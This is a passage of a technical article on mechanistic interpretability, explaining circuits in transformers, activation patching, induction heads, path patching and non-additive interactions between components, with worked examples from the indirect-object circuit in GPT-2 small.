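# How circuits combine inside neural networks, and why distributed representations are hard to take apart

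## Circuits, the residual stream and the experiments that test them

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to reverse engineer neural networks. Training sets a network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, without anyone specifying what each one is for. Researchers study the weights, and the activity inside the network as it runs, to work out how it produces its answers. They usually explain a network in terms of circuits, small sets of internal parts that together carry out one behaviour, such as adding two numbers or completing a sentence with the right name. A language model carries out many behaviours with the same weights, often several on the same sentence. Researchers can understand one circuit well without knowing how it combines with others, or one part without knowing how it combines with the rest of its circuit.

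Most of the evidence on this comes from transformers, the kind of network behind current language models.

### The transformer as a sum

A transformer language model predicts the next piece of a text. It splits the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. Each layer then computes something from these vectors and adds the result back to them. The running sum at each token's position is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all the layers pass information through it.

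Two kinds of component add to the residual stream. One is the attention head, which moves information from one position to another. At the current position, the head computes a vector called a query and compares it with a vector called a key at that position and each earlier one. It gives each position a weight, called "attention", based on how well the query and key match. It then sums another vector, the value, from each position in proportion to these weights and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Separate weight matrices determine where a head reads from and what it copies, so researchers can study the two separately.

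An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector there by a matrix to get the activations of many neurons, passes each activation through a non-linear function, and multiplies the results by a second matrix to get a vector it adds to the stream. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has twelve layers, with a total of 144 attention heads and twelve MLP layers (*MechRL*, 2026).

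After the last layer the model multiplies the final vector by one more matrix, the unembedding matrix W_U, and obtains a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax exponentiates them and rescales them into probabilities. Because multiplying a sum by a matrix is the same as multiplying each term and adding up, the logits split into one contribution per part. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the split in this form:

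logits = (token vector) · W_U + Σ (output of each attention head) · W_U + Σ (output of each MLP layer) · W_U

In GPT-2 small, the final residual stream is the sum of 157 terms, not counting biases, and a researcher can calculate how far each term pushed the model towards "Mary" or "John".

The sum is exact for a single run, but the size of each term's effect depends on all the others, because the model divides the vector by its standard deviation (layer normalisation) before each layer reads the stream and again before the unembedding. Analysts commonly treat that divisor as a constant, which makes the step linear, as Ferrando and colleagues note. A deeper difficulty is that later terms depend on earlier ones. A head in layer 9 computes its output from a stream to which layers 0 to 8 have already contributed, so removing an early head deletes its own term and also changes many of the later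 ones.

A component is any part of the network that a researcher can alter separately, whether a head, an MLP layer or a feature. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and researchers usually take it to be a direction in the space of activations. Single neurons often respond to unrelated things, so researchers do not simply equate features with neurons. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, give the example of a neuron that fires for both cats and cars. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. If we draw the model as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge wherever one component feeds another, a circuit is a subset of the nodes and edges that somebody claims carries out a given behaviour. Most of the experimental work tests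 that claim.

### The task with Mary and John

The best-known circuit in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. The task suits circuit work because a simple procedure solves it: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. GPT-2 small scored the indirect object above the subject in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences that Wang and colleagues generated from 15 templates.

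Their main measure was the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. It averaged 3.56, and on a prompt with that value the model rates Mary about 35 times as probable as John. Anything that raises both names' logits equally, such as a component that detects that a name should come next, cancels out. The measure also suits a model whose components add their contributions to the logits. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that a component that adds 2 to an answer's logit may raise that answer's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the baseline, while its effect on the logit difference stays the same. They also warn that the difference can rise because an intervention has lowered the wrong answer's logit, so it helps to check the two logits separately.

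### Ablation and activation patching

The simplest way to test whether a component matters is to remove it and see how the model's behavior changes. This is called ablation, and its versions differ in what replaces the component's output. Zero ablation sets the output to zero. But zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the average output as a kind of constant; Wang and colleagues found the results noisy. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over a set of inputs, which erases whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant. The choice of set therefore matters. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over IOI sentences would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice, which the model uses to do the task. Resample ablation substitutes the component's output on a different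 input.

That last version is one half of activation patching, in which a researcher copies activations between two runs. For example, the clean prompt could be the Mary and John sentence. The corrupted prompt would change one word, so that the second half reads "Mary gave a drink to" and the right answer becomes John. The logit of Mary minus the logit of John might be 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one.

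In denoising, the researcher runs the clean prompt and saves the activations, then runs the corrupted prompt but overwrites one activation with its saved clean value. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, score the result as the fraction of the distance recovered, (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted). If the logit difference is 3 on the clean run and −3 on the corrupted run, a patch that moves it to 0 scores 0.5. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, applied denoising to a pair of prompts of the same form, overwriting the whole residual stream at one layer and one position at a time. In the early layers, the patch worked only at the second subject, the one word that differs. Around layers 7 and 8 the effective position shifted to the final token, so something in those layers carries the information there.

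Noising instead puts corrupted values into the clean run. Wang and colleagues noised four of the model's 144 heads at once, all in layers 7 and 8, using values from sentences in which the two names had swapped roles. This changed the average logit difference over their dataset from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model favored the wrong name almost as strongly as it had favored the right one.

Denoising tests whether a component is sufficient to restore a behaviour, while noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with two toy circuits. In the first, component C gives the right answer only when A and B both do. Denoising A alone doesn't restore the answer, because B is still corrupted, but noising A alone breaks it. In the second, C needs only one of them to be right. Denoising either A or B restores the answer, and noising just one doesn't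 change it, because the other is still intact. Neither method reveals a component that behaves identically on both prompts.

### What the heads do

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits using path patching, a refinement that changes a component's effect only along chosen paths. They identified 26 attention heads in seven groups. In their notation, 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

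| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name has occurred before |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Use that copied information to detect the repetition by a second route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the last token and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
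| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the last token, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over when the name movers are missing |

The evidence for the individual roles is fairly direct. The name movers give the indirect object an average attention of 0.59. When Wang and colleagues simulated perfect attention to a name and read off what a name mover would write, that name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. The negative name movers are harder to explain. Wang and colleagues speculate that they help the model hedge against confident mistakes.

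The S-inhibition heads are one of the cleaner examples of effects that add. They transmit which name to avoid (a token signal) and where that name first appears (a position signal). Wang and colleagues built six sets of sentences, one for each combination of a correct or reversed position signal with a correct, random or reversed token signal, and patched the four heads from each set. With correct signals coded as +1, reversed as −1 and random as 0, the logit difference was roughly 2.31 × position + 0.99 × token, with an average error of 7% of the baseline.

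Patching heads one at a time would have missed much of this circuit. When Zhang and Nanda tried this, swapping the second subject as above and measuring the effect by logit difference, they detected three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers.

### Faithfulness and completeness

Faithfulness is how much of the model's behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit is ablated. When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every attention head outside their circuit, the logit difference stayed within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance. Later work usually rescales the measure. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) sets 1 as the full model and 0 as the model with the circuit's components ablated too. A circuit can score above 1, and leaving out components that work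 against the right answer, like the negative name movers, can raise its score.

High faithfulness is weaker evidence for a circuit than it seems. Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using an even mixture of two tasks, arithmetic and matching objects to boxes. The resulting circuit scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on the boxes, although the circuit for arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on the boxes, so a faithful circuit can evidently combine two mechanisms. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of equal size from the same discovery method and finds that faithfulness sometimes ranks the worse one higher. In one group of such misranked pairs, choosing the more faithful circuit lowered performance on new prompts by an average of 11.75 percentage points.

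Several 2026 papers still use IOI, even though the original study dates from 2022 and GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, is tiny next to current models. IOI remains useful because a method for finding circuits needs a case where people already have an answer to compare with. *IBCircuit* (2026) tests whether a new search method can reproduce the published circuit, and *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) includes the task in its measurements of how much discovered circuits vary. But the circuit is so well known that IOI is a doubtful test of whether an AI system can discover anything. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a description of the circuit by GPT-5 that appeals to the heads "reported" in the literature and wrongly credits the work to Anthropic. The circuit is also less general than its name suggests. Rai and colleagues varied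 the wording and complexity of the task in three models, and each variant's circuit stayed faithful on the other variant in only 3 of 21 pairs.

Completeness is stricter than faithfulness because it requires the circuit to contain every component that matters, including those that matter only when others are removed. Wang and colleagues motivate it with a model that runs two identical circuits and needs only one of them to succeed. Either circuit alone is perfectly faithful but incomplete, because it leaves out the other. To test completeness, researchers remove the same set of components K from the circuit C and from the whole model M, then compare what is left. If F is the average logit difference, then |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small for every K inside C.

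There are too many possible sets of components to test them all. The 26-head circuit tracked the model well when the removed set K was chosen at random or was a whole group of heads. Wang and colleagues then used a greedy search to choose K one component at a time, making the gap between circuit and model as large as possible. The gap reached 3.09, close to the entire logit difference. The sets this search found mixed heads from several groups and usually had no obvious meaning. The MLP layers, which the study left out of its circuit, show the same difficulty more plainly. Removing any single MLP layer after the first left performance good, but removing all of them after the first left the model unable to do the task, so testing layers one at a time did not reveal how much the task depended on them together.

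## How one component feeds another

Elhage and colleagues worked out how earlier attention heads change what later ones do. They studied small transformers without MLP layers, where they could trace much of the computation through the weights.

### Where a head looks and what it copies

A head has four weight matrices. W_Q, W_K and W_V turn the vector x at a position into a query, a key and a value, and W_O turns the weighted sum of values into a vector of the residual stream's size. These matrices only matter in pairs. Leaving out a constant divisor, the score that position i gives to position j is the query at i times the key at j:

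score(i, j) = (W_Q x_i)ᵀ (W_K x_j) = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

A softmax turns the scores at position i into attention weights A(i, j) that add up to 1. The head then adds this vector to the stream at position i:

Σ_j A(i, j) · W_OV x_j, where W_OV = W_O W_V

The QK part determines where the head attends, and the OV part determines what it copies. This separation can cause errors. Suppose a head in a one-layer model attends from "in" or "at" back to "keep" and raises the logits of "mind" and "bay", which helps the model predict "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". The OV part receives only "keep", whether the head attends from "in" or "at", so the head must also raise the logit of "bay" after "keep in" and of "mind" after "keep at". Elhage and colleagues found errors of this type frequently.

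An earlier head's output is one term in the x that a later head reads, and it can enter through the later head's query, key or value. Elhage and colleagues call these Q-, K- and V-composition. For each, a matrix product describes how strongly the two heads can interact. The examples below come from the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small.

| Route | Matrix product | What the earlier head changes | Example |
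|---|---|---|---|
| Query | W_QK(late)ᵀ · W_OV(early) | Where the later head looks from this position | S-inhibition heads turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Key | W_QK(late) · W_OV(early) | Whether the later head looks at this position | Previous-token heads tell induction heads what came before |
| Value | W_OV(late) · W_OV(early) | What the later head copies from this position | S-inhibition heads carry the duplicate-token signal to the last token |

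If the earlier head writes only in directions that the later one does not read, the product is zero and the two heads do not interact by that route. This is easy to arrange because a typical head in these models worked with 64 dimensions, while the stream had 768.

Unlike Q- and K-composition, V-composition doesn't change the later head's attention pattern. The two heads together act like an additional head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. Its attention pattern is A(late)·A(early), and its copying matrix is W_OV(late)·W_OV(early). For example, two heads that each attend one token back form a virtual head that attends two tokens back.

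### The induction head, step by step

An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. Given the sequence A B C A, it predicts B. A single head cannot easily do this by matching tokens, because it would find the earlier A and copy A. An earlier component has to record at B's position that the token before it was A.

A previous-token head in the first layer does that. In the example below, the text starts with a marker, as in the models that Elhage and colleagues trained. The scores are made up.

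| Position | Token | Copied in by the previous-token head | Induction head's score from position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start marker | start marker | 0 |
| 1 | A | start marker | 0 |
| 2 | B | A | 5 |
| 3 | C | B | 0 |
| 4 | A | C | 0 |

1. At each position, the previous-token head attends one place back and copies that token into directions of the stream that the position's own token does not occupy. Position 2 now holds both "B" and "the token before was A". (Position 0 has only itself to attend to.)
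2. At position 4, the induction head in the second layer computes its query from the current token, A. Its keys come from the copied tokens, not from the tokens themselves.
3. If e_A is the embedding of A, the score for position 2 is e_Aᵀ · W_QK(induction) · W_OV(previous) · e_A. The left-hand A comes from position 4 and the right-hand A from position 1. The product of the two middle matrices gives a high score when the tokens match.
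4. The softmax gives position 2 a weight of e⁵ / (e⁵ + 4), or 97%.
5. The OV part reads the token at position 2 itself, B, and raises B's logit.

If we remove the previous-token head, all five scores are 0 and each position gets 20% of the attention, so the induction head no longer favours B over C. The previous-token head may have no direct effect on the logits, in which case a researcher who looked only at each head's direct effect would miss it.

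Elhage and colleagues tested this account on random tokens repeated three times. The induction heads still found the right positions, even though knowing which words usually go together doesn't help with random tokens. They also checked the weights. A matrix that matches or copies tokens should have mostly positive eigenvalues, and the induction heads' matching and copying matrices both did, although the authors caution that this statistic is not proof.

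*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examines the role of induction heads in larger models' ability to use earlier text in a prompt. *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?* notes that these heads emerge in training at around the same time as an abrupt change in the loss.

An induction circuit needs at least two heads, but it can use more. Elhage and colleagues reported that the only significant composition in their two-layer model was K-composition with one previous-token head. In 2023 they corrected this result because a software bug had made them measure the wrong matrix product. The corrected figures still show that connection, but two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to several recent tokens.

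### Where the sum stops being a sum

Adding vectors to the residual stream is linear, and so is multiplying them by a matrix. The interactions come from the nonlinear operations that components apply to the sum after they read it.

How much a component changes an attention head's softmax output depends on what other components have already added to the scores. Suppose a head can attend to 1,000 positions, all with a score of 0, so each gets 0.1% of its attention. If one earlier component adds 4 to the score of one position, that position's share rises to 5%. If two components each add 4, it rises to 75%, and a third would bring it to 99%. The same contribution can therefore add about 5, 70 or 24 percentage points. Components also interact before the softmax, because each score is a product of a query and a key. If the query and key both start at zero in some direction, adding 2 to only one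 of them in that direction doesn't change the score, but adding 2 to both raises it by 4.

The head then multiplies attention by value. Suppose it gives a position 1% of its attention and the value there contributes nothing to the answer's logit. Raising the attention to 80% alone has no effect. Giving the position a value worth 5 logits adds only 0.05 while the attention stays at 1%, but making both changes adds 4.

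The activation function in an MLP layer does something similar. A neuron with a bias of −1.5 and the activation function max(0, input) outputs 0 if it receives 1 from one source, but 0.5 if it receives 1 from each of two. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a toy circuit like this that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A previous-token head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there fires only when both words are present. Many transformers use GELU, a smoother function with no sharp threshold, but the output for two inputs together is still not the sum of the outputs for each alone.

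Layer normalisation makes even unrelated contributions interact. Suppose the stream has four dimensions and the logit difference is the first entry minus the second. One component writes (3, −3, 0, 0) and another writes (0, 0, 4, −4). After division by the standard deviation, the first alone gives a logit difference of 2.83, the second alone gives 0, and the two together give 1.70. The second component has no effect on the logit difference by itself, but it enlarges the divisor, which reduces the first one's effect by 40%.

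### What becomes linear when attention is fixed

Elhage and colleagues simplify the computation by running the model twice. They save every head's attention pattern in the first run, then use those patterns in the second instead of computing new ones from the queries and keys. If the model has no MLP layers and the normalisation divisors are also fixed, the logits are then a linear function of the input tokens.

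In the examples above, a value worth 5 logits at a position with 80% of the attention now always adds 4. The component that writes (3, −3, 0, 0) contributes the same amount whatever else is in the stream, because the divisor is now fixed. The neuron is still non-linear, so in a full transformer this trick makes effects linear only between one MLP layer and the next. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how attribution graphs use it to trace direct effects between features.

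Fixing attention also hides much of the composition. Suppose we replace the first A in A B C A with E. In the real model, the induction head no longer finds a match. If we impose the old attention pattern, the head still gives 97% of its attention to B and predicts B. The frozen model accurately describes what the head copied, but it doesn't explain why the head attended to B.

### How many paths there are

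With attention and normalisation fixed, an attention-only model is a product of layers. For two layers:

logits = W_U · (1 + heads of layer 2) · (1 + heads of layer 1) · W_E · tokens

W_E is the matrix that turns tokens into vectors, and each 1 stands for the residual stream carrying information past the layer unchanged. Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for every path from the input to the logits. At each layer a path either goes through one of the heads or skips them all, so a model with H heads in each of L layers has (1 + H)^L paths. With 12 heads per layer, the count is:

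| Layers | Through no head | Through one head | Through two heads | Through three or more | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| 2 | 1 | 24 | 144 | 0 | 169 |
| 3 | 1 | 36 | 432 | 1,728 | 2,197 |
| 4 | 1 | 48 | 864 | 27,648 | 28,561 |

Twelve such layers, the number in GPT-2 small, have about 23 trillion paths through values alone, even without counting MLP layers. A second-layer head's query is also a sum of 13 terms, one from the token and one from each first-layer head, and so is its key. Its attention score therefore has 169 terms.

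Most of these paths may matter very little. Elhage and colleagues measured how much the longer ones matter by fixing the attention patterns and running the model repeatedly, first with only the direct path, then with paths through one head, then with paths through two. In their two-layer model, the 144 virtual heads together had little effect on the loss. They suspected that virtual heads matter more in larger models. The measurement leaves out Q- and K-composition, which the induction heads depend on.

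### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching changes a component's output for everything downstream, so it cannot distinguish a direct effect from an indirect one. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two cases that look the same under this method. In the first, component A affects the model's output only through component B. In the second, A affects the model's output directly, and B also reads from A and amplifies or partly cancels the signal.

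Path patching separates direct effects from indirect ones. In the version Wang and colleagues introduced, they replace a sender head's output with its output on a different prompt and keep all the other heads at their original outputs. They record what a chosen receiver computes under these conditions, then run the original prompt again, changing only the receiver to its recorded value. If the answer changes, the sender acts on the receiver without any other head in between. However, Wang and colleagues let the MLP layers recompute, so a "direct" effect between two heads could still pass through an MLP layer.

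The same approach works for MLP layers. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) examines how the model completes a span of years with an end year later than the start year. Patching only the path from MLP layer 10 to the logits, without changing what layer 11 receives, tests whether layer 10 directly favours later years.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. They rewrite the network so that every path has its own copy of the input. For two layers f₀ and f₁ with a residual stream, the output is:

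f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

All four copies of x normally have the same value. To patch the path that goes through both layers, the researcher changes only x₃. A hypothesis lists the paths that matter, and the researcher tests it by feeding a different input into all the other paths. If the hypothesis is right, the output should hardly change.

They applied this to the induction heads of a two-layer attention-only model on ordinary web text. On their scale, an account scores 100% if the loss stays the same on every token, and 0% if it is as inaccurate as assuming that the induction heads do not matter. The minimal account, in which keys come from the previous-token head and queries and values come directly from the tokens, scored only 28.2%. Adding paths through first-layer heads that read a token at its own position raised the score to 48.6%. Allowing matches on up to three recent tokens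 raised it to 55.2%.

Much of the rest came from one induction head, which also attended to earlier tokens that tend to recur, such as names, whether or not the current token matched anything. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call this parroting. The scores for parroting and induction are added together before a single softmax, so each can take attention from the other. Including the paths for parroting raised the explained share to 73.5%. The textbook induction circuit therefore exists in this model, but it describes only part of what the model's induction heads do.

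Path patching has the same weakness as faithfulness. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that a set of paths can pass the test while leaving out redundant components.

The result also depends on the replacement input. In GPT-2 small, when the researchers gave two heads a noisy version of a number in the prompt, the chance that the model continued with another number fell from 88% to 82–84%. When they substituted a different number, the chance stayed at 88%. Those heads may help detect that a number is present, and swapping one number for another cannot show this because a number is still there.

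The effects of separate paths also do not necessarily add up. In the formula above, let f₀(x) = x and f₁(y) = max(0, y − 1.5), with an original input of 1 and a replacement of 0. The output is 2.5. Changing x₃ alone lowers it to 2, and so does changing x₂ alone. Changing both also gives 2, so the joint effect is 0.5, while the separate effects sum to 1. The next section defines this gap as a joint interaction. Testing combinations of paths would reveal such gaps, but the number of candidate paths already makes the method computationally demanding, as Barez and colleagues note, and the number of combinations grows much faster.

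## When the effects of components do not add up

Suppose ablating one head lowers the logit difference by 1 and ablating another lowers it by 2. If ablating both lowers it by 3, the effects add up, and the separate tests are enough to predict the joint effect. If ablating both lowers it by 2.2 or by 5, the heads interact. The joint interaction is the effect of altering several components together minus the sum of their separate effects, so it is −0.8 in the first case and +2 in the second. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) calls joint effects below the sum subadditive and those above it superadditive.

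Write E(A) for the fall in the logit difference when a researcher alters component A. For two components, the joint interaction is:

I(A, B) = E(A, B) − E(A) − E(B)

Three components have three pairs, plus one term for whatever the pairs do not account for:

E(A, B, C) = E(A) + E(B) + E(C) + I(A, B) + I(A, C) + I(B, C) + I(A, B, C)

In general, the effect of altering a set S is a sum with one term for every non-empty subset T of S:

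E(S) = Σ_T I(T), where I(T) = Σ_{R ⊆ T} (−1)^(|T| − |R|) · E(R)

The alternating signs remove from each term everything that smaller subsets already explain. The expansion comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how the members of a group contribute to a joint result. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues prove a version for noising any set of components in a transformer in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026). Their result holds whatever the network does, so it isn't evidence that the interaction terms are large. *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the number of terms makes the expansion hard to interpret. The 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit form 325 pairs and about 67 million non-empty subsets, too many to measure.

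### Three toy gates

The simplest examples are the two toy circuits from Heimersheim and Nanda. In an AND gate, a component needs both of its inputs, A and B, to be right, while in an OR gate it needs only one of them. A third type, the ADDER gate, gets half of its output from each input. All three output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

| Gate | Effect of noising A | Effect of noising B | Effect of noising both | Joint interaction |
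|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| OR | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| ADDER | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

At the AND gate, the separate effects count the same damage twice. At the OR gate, they miss it entirely.

Testing pairs isn't always enough either. An OR gate with three inputs still works after a researcher noises any two of them, so all individual effects and pairwise interactions are 0, and only the three-way interaction is nonzero.

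### Sorting a circuit's edges into gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds the ADDER gate to the other two and gives a method for sorting a circuit's edges into the three types.

Noising finds every input of an AND or ADDER gate, and denoising finds every input of an OR or ADDER gate. What each finds at the remaining gate, OR for noising and AND for denoising, depends on the search procedure. For example, a search might noise one edge at a time and leave it corrupted if the output barely changes. At an OR gate with inputs A and B, if the search noises A first, B still keeps the output intact, so the search discards A. Noising B then makes the output collapse, so the search keeps B. If it had started with B, it would have kept A. A method that estimates each edge's effect from gradients misses both inputs, because it treats all the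 other edges as intact.

Chen and colleagues confirmed this in a one-layer transformer with two heads that each output 1. The model is an AND gate with the activation function max(0, x − 1) and an OR gate with 1 − max(0, 1 − x). For the ADDER gate, they raised one head's output to 1.5 and used max(0, x), so the model outputs 2.5 with both heads and 1 or 1.5 with only one.

The combined method finds one circuit by noising and another by denoising, then compares them. It labels an edge AND if it appears only in the noising circuit, OR if it appears only in the denoising circuit, and ADDER if it appears in both. Chen and colleagues tested the labels on IOI in GPT-2 small by removing one or two edges into the same component. The results matched the expected behavior of each gate. Removing two AND edges changed the model's output about as much as removing one. Removing one OR edge had little effect.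 Removing two ADDER edges changed the output considerably more than removing one.

They also mapped the edges found by one search method, ACDC, onto the known roles of the heads:

- **OR gates** mostly receive edges from heads with the same function. For example, several induction heads feed one S-inhibition head.
- **AND gates** mostly combine different functions. An induction head needs both duplicate-token and previous-token heads, and a name mover needs both S-inhibition and induction heads.
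- **ADDER gates** often involve MLP layers and tend to combine early and late parts of the model. The output itself adds up the three name movers.

ADDER gates contributed most to the output across three tasks and three search methods. This is some of the better evidence that circuits are mainly additive, with AND and OR gates making smaller corrections.

The combined method also does better on completeness, which Chen and colleagues test by removing the circuit from the model and measuring how far performance falls. Removing a combined circuit lowered performance more than removing a noising circuit with the same number of edges. The combined circuits also varied less between random seeds. With 1,000 edges on IOI and a search method called Edge Pruning, two noising circuits differed at about 90 more edges than two combined circuits did. Faithfulness was mostly no better than with noising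 alone, as expected, since an OR gate needs only one working input.

The counts of each type of gate in GPT-2 are much less reliable, because they vary with the search method. ACDC, which keeps every edge whose effect exceeds a threshold, found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges. Edge Pruning, which learns which edges to keep, found far more ADDER edges. Chen and colleagues attribute this to how Edge Pruning scores edges. If an AND gate has two inputs and a total effect of 0.8, each input edge gets a score of only 0.4, so the search is more likely to drop it.

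The labels also depend on the sizes of the two circuits. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising one, it will contain ADDER edges that the smaller one leaves out, and the method will label them AND. Chen and colleagues therefore match the two sizes, which is reasonable but not the only possible convention. An edge can also be labeled ADDER without being additive. If noising it lowers performance by 0.8 and denoising it restores 0.4, both searches may keep it, even though the first effect is twice the second.

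Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the gates to compare circuits for different tasks. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, they point out that two circuits can share a component without a real conflict if that component is one of several interchangeable inputs to an OR gate.

### One component in two contexts

The gap between noising and denoising is itself informative. Let Y be the logit difference. A component M can be clean or corrupted, and so can everything else, which gives four possible runs.

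noising effect = Y(M clean, rest clean) − Y(M corrupted, rest clean)

denoising effect = Y(M clean, rest corrupted) − Y(M corrupted, rest corrupted)

Both measure what a clean M is worth, but in different surroundings. The difference between them is the context interaction, which gives the identity at the centre of Vaidyanathan and colleagues' paper:

noising effect = denoising effect + context interaction

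The arithmetic is simple, and they connect it to causal mediation analysis, the statistical study of how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. In those terms, denoising isolates the effect that passes through M. Noising also includes how much that effect is amplified or dampened by the rest of the model, meaning everything that reaches the residual stream without going through M, such as the output of earlier layers and of the other heads in M's layer. Later layers recompute in all four runs.

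In any gate with only two inputs, A and B, the context interaction and the joint interaction are equal and opposite, because B is the only other component. At the AND gate, noising A lowers the output by 1 and denoising A leaves it unchanged, so the context interaction is +1, while the joint interaction was −1. At the OR gate, the signs are reversed. With more components, the two quantities need not be equal and opposite.

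Vaidyanathan and colleagues also derive how large the context interaction can be. Let δ_M be the change in M's output between the two prompts, δ_B the change in everything that bypasses M, and H̄ the average matrix of second derivatives of Y with respect to the residual stream over the region between the four runs. Then:

context interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

|context interaction| ≤ |δ_M| · |δ_B| · (maximum curvature in that region)

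Suppose the output is the product of a query and a key, both 0 in the corrupted run and 2 in the clean one. The mixed second derivative of the output with respect to the query and key is 1, so the interaction is 2 × 2 × 1 = 4. If the prompts were close enough that each value changed by only 1, the interaction would be 1. The interaction is zero if changing the prompt doesn't affect M, if it affects only M, or if the effects of the two changes add.

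To check the formula, Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the outputs of six heads from their clean values to their corrupted ones. The interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved, as the formula suggests.

The bound isn't yet a practical way to predict interactions, because it requires knowing the curvature of everything downstream. Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, addresses part of this problem for ablations that edit a model's weights. Khemais bounded how strongly an attention head's output responds to a change in one key or value, and this second bound held at all twelve sites tested in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Chaining the second bound across many layers is untested and would probably give a loose bound. In the same model, the interaction was measurable on three of five instances of the indirect-object task, which is mixed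 evidence from a small sample.

### How often noising and denoising disagree

If context interactions were always small, noising and denoising would rank a model's heads in nearly the same order. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Task | Model | Difference between the prompts | Rank correlation |
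|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | The names swap places | 0.919 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | The start year changes to one ending in 01 | 0.513 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | Three unrelated names replace the originals | 0.509 |
| IOI | GPT-2 medium | Three unrelated names replace the originals | 0.15 |
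| Greater-than | GPT-2 XL | The start year changes to one ending in 01 | 0.10 |

The two IOI rows for GPT-2 small are the most useful comparison because they share a model and a task. The correlation still falls from 0.919 to 0.509 when the corrupted prompt differs more from the original. So an interaction depends partly on the experiment, as we would expect from the curvature formula.

I would be more cautious about the lowest figures.

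The correlation covers every head in the model, including many with effects close to zero. Tiny differences can reorder those heads without changing which heads matter.

Interactions are nearly absent from Tracr models, a popular kind of test case. Tracr compiles a human-written program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know the correct circuit in advance and can check whether a search method finds it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured context interactions in all 129 Tracr programs in the InterpBench benchmark. In 99 of them, every interaction was below 0.00001. In the other 30, nearly half of the interactions were zero, even when counting only cases where patching the component changed the output.

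Interactions are rare in Tracr programs because Tracr stores each variable in its own directions of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. An interaction occurs only when an operation combines the patched variable with something else that the corruption also changes, for example by comparing two counts. Trained models do not separate variables this cleanly. A search method that does well on Tracr programs has therefore hardly been tested on interactions.

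### Three patterns among the indirect-object heads

Vaidyanathan and colleagues then looked at the individual heads of the indirect-object circuit, using 1,000 pairs of prompts. Each pair had a clean prompt and a corrupted one with the same template but three unrelated names. The averages below are in units of logit difference.

| Head | Role | Denoising effect | Noising effect | Context interaction |
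|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.58 | 0.29 | −2.28 |
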